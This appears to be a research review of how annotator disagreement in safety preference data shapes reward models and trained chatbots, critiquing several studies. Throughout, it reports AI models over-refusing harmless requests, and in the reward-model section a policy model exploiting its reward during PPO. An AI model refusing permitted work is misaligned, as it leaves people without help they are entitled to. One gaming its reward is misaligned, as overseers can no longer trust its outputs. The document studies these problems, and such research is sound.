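Models can also learn to over-refuse without any human safety ratings. When Mu and colleagues used smaller grader models for Rule-Based Rewards, the trained models refused more harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) took its safety scores from an automated moderation system, and still included harmless prompts in training to stop the model from refusing everything. Kim and Kumar report that teaching models to reason before answering only partly reduces over-refusal, because the reasoning often justifies a decision the model would have made anyway.

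The evidence best supports the third explanation, that datasets contain too few bad refusals. OpenAI ended the blanket refusals by changing the answers in the data without changing who judged them. This was one repair at one company, but other experiments also show how much a reward model depends on a few examples. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%).

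Gaps in the data may also explain why some models refuse harmless questions about particular groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data than in the helpfulness part. They removed prompts containing any of 50 identity terms and retrained their models. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. The retrained models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement probably came from the models becoming less cautious in general.

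However, missing examples can't easily explain all of OpenAI's results. After the repair, every harmless prompt in the training data was paired with an example of a bad refusal, but the model still refused about 15% of harmless requests. Perhaps 50 stock refusals were too few to represent all the ways a model can decline. People also disagree about which prompts are harmless, and adding more refusals wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

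Vague instructions probably contributed to the problem before rating began. OpenAI's annotators had detailed rules for scoring answers, but the request for varied answers didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their answers. More detailed scoring rules wouldn't have fixed that. A developer could have noticed the omission before paying for ratings by counting the refusals among the answers to harmless prompts.

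## Is disagreement error, unclear instructions or a difference in values?

Suppose seven annotators call the answer that gives a drug dose for the barking dog unsafe, and three call it safe. The three may have overlooked the dose. The guidelines may not mention veterinary drugs, so each annotator had to guess what the developer wanted. Or all ten may have read everything carefully and still disagree about whether helping a dog-sitter is worth the risk to the dog.

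The developer needs to know why annotators disagree because each cause has a different remedy. Spot checks and extra training reduce mistakes, while unclear guidelines need rewriting. If annotators hold different values, somebody has to decide whose view counts, and more training would only teach the minority to give the expected answer. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and preserve every label as a sincere opinion when many are misclicks. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a majority vote treats all these cases alike.

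It is also possible that an annotator has no settled preference and picks an answer because the task requires one.

### Answers without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before debating how to combine them. It draws on about sixty years of research into surveys and decision-making.

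Survey researchers call an answer a "non-attitude" when the person giving it has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Offering an "I don't know" option changes survey results a lot.

People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. They react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, and they sometimes choose A over B but then give B the higher score. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four still leans towards A, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference. Non-attitudes, where the person has no preference to report, should be removed.

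Annotators can also read the criterion differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. All three may have stable preferences, so asking them the same question again won't expose the problem, and the developer has to change the question.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

Few preference datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for near-repeats in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they scored the harmfulness of prompts. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM or 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called an annotator inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed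 by at least 15 points out of 100, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences.

By this measure, annotators were inconsistent on 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673).

The best evidence comes from 44 of the PRISM cases, in which a participant gave different scores to the same model's identical answer to the same prompt. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about burying a geocache received 89 and 15 from the same person. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

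That classification depends on how the researchers interpreted the content. They treated unstable scores for greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting. But PRISM participants scored several answers at a time, so a plain "Hi there!" might deserve a lower score next to a warmer reply than next to a garbled one.

### Do similar prompts deserve similar scores?

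The overall rates are much less convincing than the 44 repeats. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same answer. In the other 71, the participant gave different scores to different answers, as participants are asked to do.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, and their appendix gives a similar rate for a larger set of about 44,000 pairs. That larger set may consist mostly of rival answers to the same prompt, because PRISM contains a similar number of such pairs. Participants scored up to four answers to their opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 pairs across 8,011 conversations. The 56% therefore probably shows mostly how often people liked one model's answer better than another's.

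The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought the two prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. For example, they considered a request for pupils' personal details more invasive than a question about how a school records grades. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected a careful annotator to do.

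The remaining three pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged that only the wording differed.

| Subject of both prompts | Scores within 15 points | 16 to 30 apart | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% |

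Wording clearly affected the scores on the two technical subjects, which is sometimes reasonable. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output. A reader who knows little about reactors could take the second for an engineering question, and annotators scored it 15 points lower on average. It is harder to defend the annotator who gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

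Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of consistency for their main result on harm labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and checked whether each annotator's scores varied less within a theme than across random prompts. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average.

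This doesn't mean that error spoiled 18.6% of the labels, because the consistency measure also depends on the prompts in each theme. If a theme contains both mild and severe prompts, an annotator who carefully tells them apart will look less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt a 70. A theme full of severe prompts pushes scores towards 100, which makes them more similar. In the researchers' statistical model, the theme affected the consistency measure more than the annotator did.

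The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. According to the appendix, 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%) changed label when the researchers drew five-person panels from only the more consistent half. The 18.6% seems to include another 11 prompts that changed when they drew panels from only the less consistent half.

Still, some people give the same answer very different scores, and a developer can't easily screen them out in advance because age, gender, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were.

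### Working out an annotator's rules

Asking an annotator the same question again shows whether they are consistent, but not what they are reacting to. Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, tried to infer this from existing labels. They had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases in the BeaverTails data, then merged near-duplicates, which left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". They used software to mark which concepts appeared in each text, usually about ten. They then fit a simple model, which they call an annotator policy model, to predict one annotator's labels from these concepts.

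One version of the model is a list of rules, each requiring one or more concepts to be present in the text. A text counts as safe unless a rule applies, and no rule can make a text safer. This prevents silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food". The concepts record only what is in the text, not whether it is harmful, so two annotators' rules should differ only where they disagree about what is harmful.

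To check the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts while playing "Alice", who considers weapons harmless, and then "Bob", who considers drugs harmless. The rules fitted to Alice's labels correctly relied on drugs, and those fitted to Bob's on weapons.

The models matched the labels of five ordinary model annotators on 71% to 83% of new texts. Accuracy was above 80% for only some of the five, although the paper's summary gives that figure for accuracy in general. When most texts are safe, accuracy can be high even if many unsafe texts are missed. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the rule lists caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the model annotators had called unsafe.

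Any two of the five model annotators also gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, even when both models came from the same family. Tiredness can't explain this, but the datasets came without detailed guidelines, which left room for interpretation, and some of the models were small and probably made mistakes. A developer who replaces a group of people with one model will no longer see disagreement, even though a different model would have labeled at least one in ten of these answers differently.

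The method's most practical use may be finding annotators who misread the instructions. In DICES-350, annotators were asked to judge only whether the chatbot's response was safe, whatever the user had written. Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts for this dataset, including actions such as changing the subject, and compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the safety experts' labels. Some annotators' rules marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely, so these annotators had apparently judged the whole conversation instead of just the response.

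Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both responses acceptable. The researchers treat these cases as gaps in the policy, which didn't make clear whether deflecting is good enough.

They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks warmly about nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators called this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College-educated annotators objected to an answer that suggested tea for a cough, which could count as medical advice, but annotators with at most a high school education did not. These examples are suggestive, but 350 conversations are few for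 learning rules that combine several concepts. The researchers warn against using group rules to predict what an individual will think.

The developer also can't tell from the rules why an annotator follows them. An annotator who flags every conversation with a racist user may have misread the task, or may have understood it and think that a chatbot shouldn't stay friendly with a racist. The developer would have to ask, and people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

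### When trained experts disagree

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or poor instructions, experts with a shared rubric should mostly agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*. They wrote messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 answers from four chatbots. Three psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm, after spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

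The raters agreed poorly. The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.27 overall, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Values ranged from 0.09, for whether an answer set proper boundaries and made the chatbot's limits clear, to 0.30, for active listening.

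Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one expert scoring high whenever the others scored low, but alpha can also be negative when one expert simply scores every answer higher than another does. Suppose one expert gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their scores for the same answer always differ, while two scores drawn at random from all their scores differ only half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5 = −1.

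One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that a high score required the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The psychiatrists also had different general priorities. Expert A looked first for direct harm. Expert B worried that a cold but safe answer would make someone close the chat and never seek help, and Expert C put the most weight on cultural context. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, because an expert would have had to give up their own clinical philosophy to agree with the others.

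That seems too pessimistic for boundaries. One more line in the rubric, stating whether an answer must make clear that it comes from an AI, would probably have removed most of the difference between the experts' scores, though they might still have argued about whether the line was a good idea. The experts disagreed both because the rubric left this question open and because they answered it according to different values. Oesterling and colleagues similarly argue that clarifying a vague phrase in a policy often means choosing somebody's values.

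The rest of the study is harder to interpret. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistently they would have scored the same answer again. If most of the answers were about equally good, the intraclass correlation would be low even if the experts differed only slightly. The experts' average deviation was about half a point on the five-point scale. It was largest for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, at about 0.60, and smallest for ADHD, at 0.46, which is a worrying pattern but not a large difference.

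The harm scores are also somewhat confusing, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but treats Expert C's averages of more than 4.7 on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw the most harm. If 5 did mean best on those scales, C saw the least harm.

### How much do age, gender and culture explain?

The psychiatrists differed as individuals, but many supporters of diverse annotation expect values to differ between groups. Saakyan and colleagues measured this in eight datasets. The largest was D3, in which people from 21 countries scored how offensive texts were. One of their statistical models covered 139,184 of these scores, from 4,075 people. Its inputs were each person's age and gender, and their country's position on the two value scales (traditional versus secular, and survival versus self-expression).

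Several of the effects were statistically significant. For example, women's scores were 0.06 points higher than men's (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.10). But age, gender and cultural values together explained only about 1% of the variance. The other shares in the table come from the variances the researchers report for the same model.

| Source of variation in the scores | Approximate share |
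|---|---|
| Age, gender and cultural values | 1% |
| How strict each person is in general, beyond those characteristics | 21% |
| Differences between texts and topics | 22% |
| Everything else | 56% |

With thousands of annotators, researchers can be confident that even an effect this small is real, because statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. But a gap of 0.06 is small compared with the scores' standard deviation of about 1.4. If half the annotators are women, each sex's average is 0.03 points from the overall average, so the gap contributes only 0.03², or 0.0009, to a total variance of about 2. If a randomly chosen woman and man score the same text, the woman will give the higher score about 51% of the time, ignoring ties.

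Culture makes more difference than gender. In a model that sorts countries into cultural zones, annotators from the strictest zone scored texts about half a point higher than those from the most lenient. But a random annotator from the strictest zone would give a higher score than one from the most lenient zone only about 61% of the time. Averaged over the eight datasets, demographics and cultural zones each explained about 5% of the differences in how strict annotators were.

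These figures are a good reason not to guess someone's judgement from their age, gender or country. They don't show that groups agree about everything, because the model gives each group a single adjustment that applies to every text. If one group objects more to insults about religion and another to insults about sexuality, the two differences can cancel out. All five annotators from traditional, self-expression countries considered one D3 comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The model counts most of such a difference under "everything else", together with misclicks and passing moods.

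The researchers estimate that about 10% of items would draw objections from only one cultural group, and this estimate is meant to capture such cases. DICES-990 covers only two of the four cultural groups. Some of those items were probably included by chance, because even if both groups were really split evenly over a conversation, the method would still label it culturally sensitive about 30% of the time.

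### How to tell the causes apart

A developer can learn a lot by labelling a small part of the data more carefully. The cheapest check is to have annotators label some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. A reliable estimate of one annotator's consistency needs 15 to 20 repeats. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

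The developer can then compare how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose they had agreed with themselves on 90%, as they would if they made a random slip on about one choice in 20. Two people with identical views would agree about 90% of the time, so slips alone couldn't explain the 72.6%, and the annotators' stable judgements would have to differ on about 22% of comparisons. But if they had agreed with themselves only 73% of the time, slips and non-attitudes could explain all the disagreement, and the data would contain no evidence of different values. People may remember their earlier choices, so this test probably makes them look somewhat more stable than they are.

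Rewording items can test whether annotators form their preferences on the spot. The developer rewrites perhaps 10% to 15% of the items without changing their meaning, and some annotators judge both versions a few days apart. "What can I give my neighbour's dog to make it sleep?" could become "What would put the dog next door to sleep?", although some readers might find that more sinister. Adding "I'm looking after it this week" would change the question. Several people should check that the versions are equivalent, not just one researcher as in the PluriHarms analysis. An annotator who judges exact repeats the same way but reworded versions differently is probably forming a preference on the spot.

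Next, the developer should ask for reasons only on the items where steady annotators still disagree, because asking everyone about everything would cost too much. It can ask which part of the answer decided the label, which guideline applied and who the annotator imagined was asking. An annotator who judged the user's message instead of the answer needs training. If several people can't find a guideline that covers veterinary drugs, the policy has a gap. If one annotator pictured a dog-sitter and another an angry neighbour, the prompt lacks context. If both pictured the same person but disagree about how much risk to the dog is acceptable, they differ in values. People can misreport their reasons, so it helps to check the stated reasons against rules fitted to their labels.

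The last step is to revise the guideline and test it. The developer randomly assigns annotators to the old or the new version and has both groups label the same disputed items. Random assignment matters because annotators also improve with practice, which is one reason the rise in agreement on BeaverTails is hard to interpret. If annotators using the new guideline agree with each other more than those using the old one, the old wording caused at least some of the disagreement.

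But a guideline can also produce agreement by telling people to set their own views aside, so the developer should ask annotators separately whether they think the new guideline is right. If nearly everyone applies it the same way but 40% think it is wrong, their values still differ, and the developer has to decide whose view the guideline should follow.

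## How the treatment of disagreement changes the trained model

Suppose again that seven of ten annotators in the barking-dog example prefer answer A to answer B, which gives the drug and dose. If the developer keeps all ten labels, the reward model learns a moderate preference for A. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the reward model is trained as if all ten annotators preferred A. If the developer requires consensus, the pair is discarded, and the model's behaviour on such requests depends on what it learns from other pairs, most of which are easier to judge.

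With only a few annotators, consensus can also distort the data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs like this one, people in general split 70/30 on each, and three randomly chosen annotators label each pair. The table shows what a reward model would learn if it couldn't tell these pairs apart. The last column assumes that the starting model wrote A and B equally often and that β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.5.

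| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels for A | Labels for B | Reward difference | How often the trained model picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 1,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 0.85 | 84% |
| One random annotator | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0.85 | 84% |
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 784 | 216 | 1.29 | 93% |
| Full consensus | 370 | 343 | 27 | 2.54 | 99% |

All three annotators agree by chance on 37% of these pairs, and in 93% of those cases they choose A. A developer who keeps only the unanimous pairs would therefore think that almost everyone prefers A. Keeping one random label per pair leads to the same reward difference as keeping all three, but the estimate is noisier because it uses a third of the labels.

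None of these rules inherently favours caution. Majority vote and consensus would make the model give the drug dose nearly every time if seven in ten people preferred the answer that gives it, and would make over-refusal worse if seven in ten preferred a refusal on a boundary prompt.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali and colleagues compared these rules by training models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers from a set of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs related to gender. The prompts came from red-teaming data, a bias benchmark and BeaverTails. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to take on a role, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

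Participants rated five qualities on a five-point scale: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings in roughly 85% of cases.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change in score compared with the same models before training.

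| Rule for combining ratings | Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5 points | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 5 points | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 5 points | −0.158 |
| One random annotator | 5 points | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | 5 points | −0.039 |
| Keep all ratings | 3 points | −0.225 |
| Keep all ratings | 2 points, without "neutral" | −0.198 |

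Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that what looks like annotator noise "may be an essential safety signal".

### Is it the disagreement or the amount of data?

A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the better rules used more of the ratings. Taking one random annotator per answer keeps only 1,761 of the 5,475 toxicity ratings, but the minority's share of the labels should stay about the same. If disagreement itself helped, this rule should have beaten majority vote, which also leaves one label per answer, but it did slightly worse.

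The result for averaging is also evidence against the conclusion. Averaging hides disagreement. If one person strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, their average is "neutral", the same as if both had been neutral. Yet averaging achieved 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating.

Averaging probably does better than majority vote because it is more precise. When three people rate on a five-point scale, there is often no majority, so majority vote breaks the tie at random. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 could become any of those three numbers under majority vote, but their average always rounds to 2.

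Consensus probably did badly because it left so little data. It removed every answer that annotators rated differently, even if the difference was only between "agree" and "strongly agree", which left about 260 of the 1,761 answers. A model trained on so few examples stays close to where it started.

A fair test would use the same number of preference pairs to train under each rule, but the paper and its appendix report neither such runs nor how many pairs each rule produced. DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer, while participants rated answers one at a time. The appendix explains only that the chosen answer was the one rated higher on the quality being trained (for toxicity, presumably the less toxic one). If every rating of one answer was compared with every rating of another, three ratings of each would give up to nine pairs, while averaging the ratings would give at most one.

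Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from the whole pool, so only a few can have rated two answers to the same prompt. In many training pairs, a strict person may therefore have rated one answer and a lenient person the other. Averaging several people's ratings of each answer would reduce this problem, which is another reason to expect it to work better than using a single rating chosen at random.

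The scale comparison has a similar weakness. Everybody rated on the five-point scale, and the researchers merged categories afterwards, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" also turns some differences into ties, which give DPO nothing to learn from, and the two-point version discarded every neutral rating. The paper reports almost the same p-value (0.014) for the five-point scale's advantage over each of the other two, but calls one significant and the other marginal, so one of the values may be a misprint.

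Some of the reduction in toxicity didn't depend on toxicity ratings. Training only on emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15, nearly as much as training on the majority vote on toxicity. All seven models were versions whose safety behaviour had been weakened or removed, so almost any training towards kinder answers might have helped.

The training algorithm also affected how much toxicity fell. On a combined set of toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, reduced it by only 0.020.

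The practical advice for a developer who has already paid for three ratings per answer is still to use all three. But the experiment doesn't show that preserving disagreement makes a model safer than averaging the ratings does.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini marked emotional awareness as either present or absent, so in each of these two comparisons it marked it present in about five more answers per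 hundred for the higher-scoring models.

All three differences were statistically significant but fairly small. The gap between women and men was about a seventh of the reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no detectable effect on the other quality.

The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, so if 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would, a gap of only about five percentage points.

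Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on their ratings lower on it. This can happen because rating every answer one point higher doesn't change which answer is rated better. These participants may have distinguished less between the answers. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more like white and liberal participants do, in which case the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked only 50 answers, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time.

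A lower toxicity score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model either. Ali and colleagues define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on groups of people. A polite message naming a sedative and a dose for the neighbour's dog would score close to zero, and so would a refusal to explain how much exercise a beagle needs. The researchers don't report how often the trained models refused. They also scored only two of the five qualities after training, and the other three include helpfulness and stereotypical bias.

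### Reward models on contested pairs

In the 70/30 example, keeping every label gives the reward model a suitably modest preference. Real reward models also have to score new pairs that have no annotator votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models can identify the pairs that annotators would disagree on.

The researchers obtained the individual annotators' labels for two general datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Excluding cases where every annotator saw at most a slight difference, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Many disagreements concerned length or format, but in a hand-checked sample from MultiPref, 20% involved a choice between two kinds of refusal and 5% involved a choice between refusing and complying.

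The team trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning. Training on every label lowered this to 67%, making the model less confident even though the annotators had agreed.

Training the reward model on every label instead of the majority label didn't help it find the pairs that people disagreed about. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a contested pair gets a smaller reward difference than an uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref, and the one trained on every label scored 0.44. Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40.

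A small difference in reward can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that people disagree strongly about them. Models that predict a range of rewards can separate these cases. In the same tests, one such model picked the preferred answer as often as the ordinary models did, and it identified contested pairs in MultiPref with an AUROC of 0.62. That is better than guessing, but the model would still miss many of them.

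*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models and weighting them to match how annotators' votes split. If 70% of annotators preferred response A and 30% preferred response B, models with about 70% of the weight would prefer A, and the rest would prefer B.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, got mixed results when they compared majority labels with labels that record each answer's share of the vote. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% versus 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, another test of preference predictions (57.1% versus 59.3%).

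The majority-label model was also badly overconfident on PPE-P. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. The vote-share model scored 0.236.

Overconfidence may matter more once a language model starts training against the reward. Fang and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model and judged its answers with a separate, stronger reward model. When the training reward came from a model trained on majority labels, answer quality soon fell as the language model learned to exploit the reward. The same happened with a reward model that predicted a range of rewards, so representing uncertainty was not enough to prevent it.

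Some reward models give each answer an average reward and a spread. Multiplying all of these values by ten leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so the votes alone can't determine the scale. Fang and colleagues set the scale by also labelling each answer as poor, middling or good. This raised RewardBench accuracy to up to 82.1% in the MultiPref experiment and kept PPO training stable. But the extra labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from the information in those labels rather than from a better treatment of disagreement.

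Other evidence suggests that the choice of rule for handling disagreement sometimes hardly matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot for social conversation, had three annotators judge which answers were more engaging. On unanimous test pairs, one type of reward model scored 70.9% when trained on unanimous pairs only, 70.6% when trained on all the labels, and 71.0% when trained on one random label per pair, compared with 66.8% before training. A second type showed equally small differences.

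Discarding disputed pairs caused no visible harm in this experiment, although it did in Ali and colleagues' study. Three people are far more likely to agree when choosing between two answers than when using a five-point scale, so a consensus rule probably removes less data here. But the test contained only unanimous pairs, so it can't show how the reward models handle disputed ones. According to the paper, the results also concern engagement, and factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

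### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Preferring one answer doesn't mean that the other is unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues that let participants accept several answers, gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both dates can be acceptable.

Picking the answer with the most support on each prompt gave answer A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14. Counting every answer that at least two of the three participants accepted gave much more even totals of 79 for A, 80 for B and 73 for C. The single-winner rule discarded 80% of C's acceptances.

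Some of A's lead may come from how ties were counted. On 44 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, but only one could be counted as the winner. If ties always went to the answer with the earlier letter, A would gain the most.

All three participants accepted at least two answers on 23 prompts, but random choices at the same overall acceptance rate would produce about 20 such prompts, so chance can again explain much of the overlap. The individual examples are more convincing than these totals. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

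Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so the effect on behaviour is an inference. An ordinary reward model might score the second answer only slightly lower than the first. Reinforcement learning with a small β could still eliminate the second answer later, because it can turn even a slight difference in reward into a near-certain choice.

A developer could avoid this by asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better, and leaving out pairs where both answers are acceptable. On dangerous requests, however, it would be a poor reason to keep an answer that two out of three annotators accepted it.

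### Tests that hide the effect

Evaluation can also penalise a model for handling disagreement cautiously. A developer might want the model to refuse whenever any annotator thinks it should. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how a language model acting as a judge would treat such a policy. On contested MultiPref pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

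The same tendency appears in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Among the 50 requests most likely to divide people, 21 received both refusals and complying answers, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. A developer choosing models by these scores would tend to reject a more cautious model, even if its caution was deliberate.

Leaderboards can also hide differences between annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. The paper estimates that on a leaderboard of ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time.

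### Large models and severe harms

There is the least evidence on the models and requests that matter most. Ali and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Fang and colleagues used PPO only on a model with 1 billion. A large current model that already has safety training would start out much less toxic than the uncensored models Ali and colleagues studied, so the rules might make less difference or affect other behavior instead, such as refusals.

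The closest result on safety data is still the jailbreak experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues. A reward model that predicted a range of rewards helped only when combined with a cautious rule for using that range. The experiment tested the reward model's choices among existing answers and did not train a chatbot with it.

Severe harms may also need different treatment from ordinary disagreements. Suppose 19 of 20 annotators prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon, and the twentieth misclicks. If the developer keeps every label, β is 1, and the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model would give the instructions one time in 20. Majority vote would remove the mistake. The false certainty it can create is a problem when people have good reasons to disagree, but here a developer wants the model to be nearly certain.

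Suitable data is also hard to find. As *Whose Gold?* points out, few preference datasets have several annotators per pair and keep their individual labels. DICES has many safety judgements per conversation, but its annotators don't choose between two answers. MultiPref's annotators do, and some of its prompts are harmful, but four annotators per pair are too few to distinguish a 70/30 split from a 90/10 split with any confidence.

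A better experiment would have at least 20 people judge each pair, including pairs about severe harms. Researchers would train on the same number of preference pairs under every rule for handling disagreement, starting from models that already have safety training. They would measure harmful answers and needless refusals separately, because a single toxicity score could improve while either got worse.
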